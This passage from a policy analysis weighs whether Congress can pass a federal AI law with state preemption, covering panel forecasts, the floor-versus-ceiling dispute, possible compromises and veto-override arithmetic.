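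The 1 December panel included people on both sides of the argument over preemption, and none of them predicted a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

### Which premise is weakest?

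The weakest premise is that enough lawmakers will accept some preemption, because "some" could mean a floor or a ceiling. If it means a floor, the premise is probably true, but developers don't get one national rule and so have little reason to accept binding duties. If it means a ceiling, developers get their rule, but the bill loses the support of the incoming Democratic leadership, the state lawmakers and quite possibly the friendliest Republican senators. Each of the last two premises is plausible alone, but it is much harder to write one bill that makes both true.

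A compromise is possible. Each side would get part of what it wants from a ceiling that took effect with the federal duties and expired after a few years, or from a floor that required every state to accept the same incident form and audit. But no sponsor has proposed either, and the elections have given Democrats less reason to do so.

Congress could also drop the trade, since it doesn't need developers' permission to regulate them. Democrats could pass the duties with a floor, or with no preemption clause, if four Republican senators agreed. The bill would then go to a president who has opposed much milder state laws, and the five premises don't account for him. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The new caucus has eight Republicans, none of whom has yet agreed to support such a bill.
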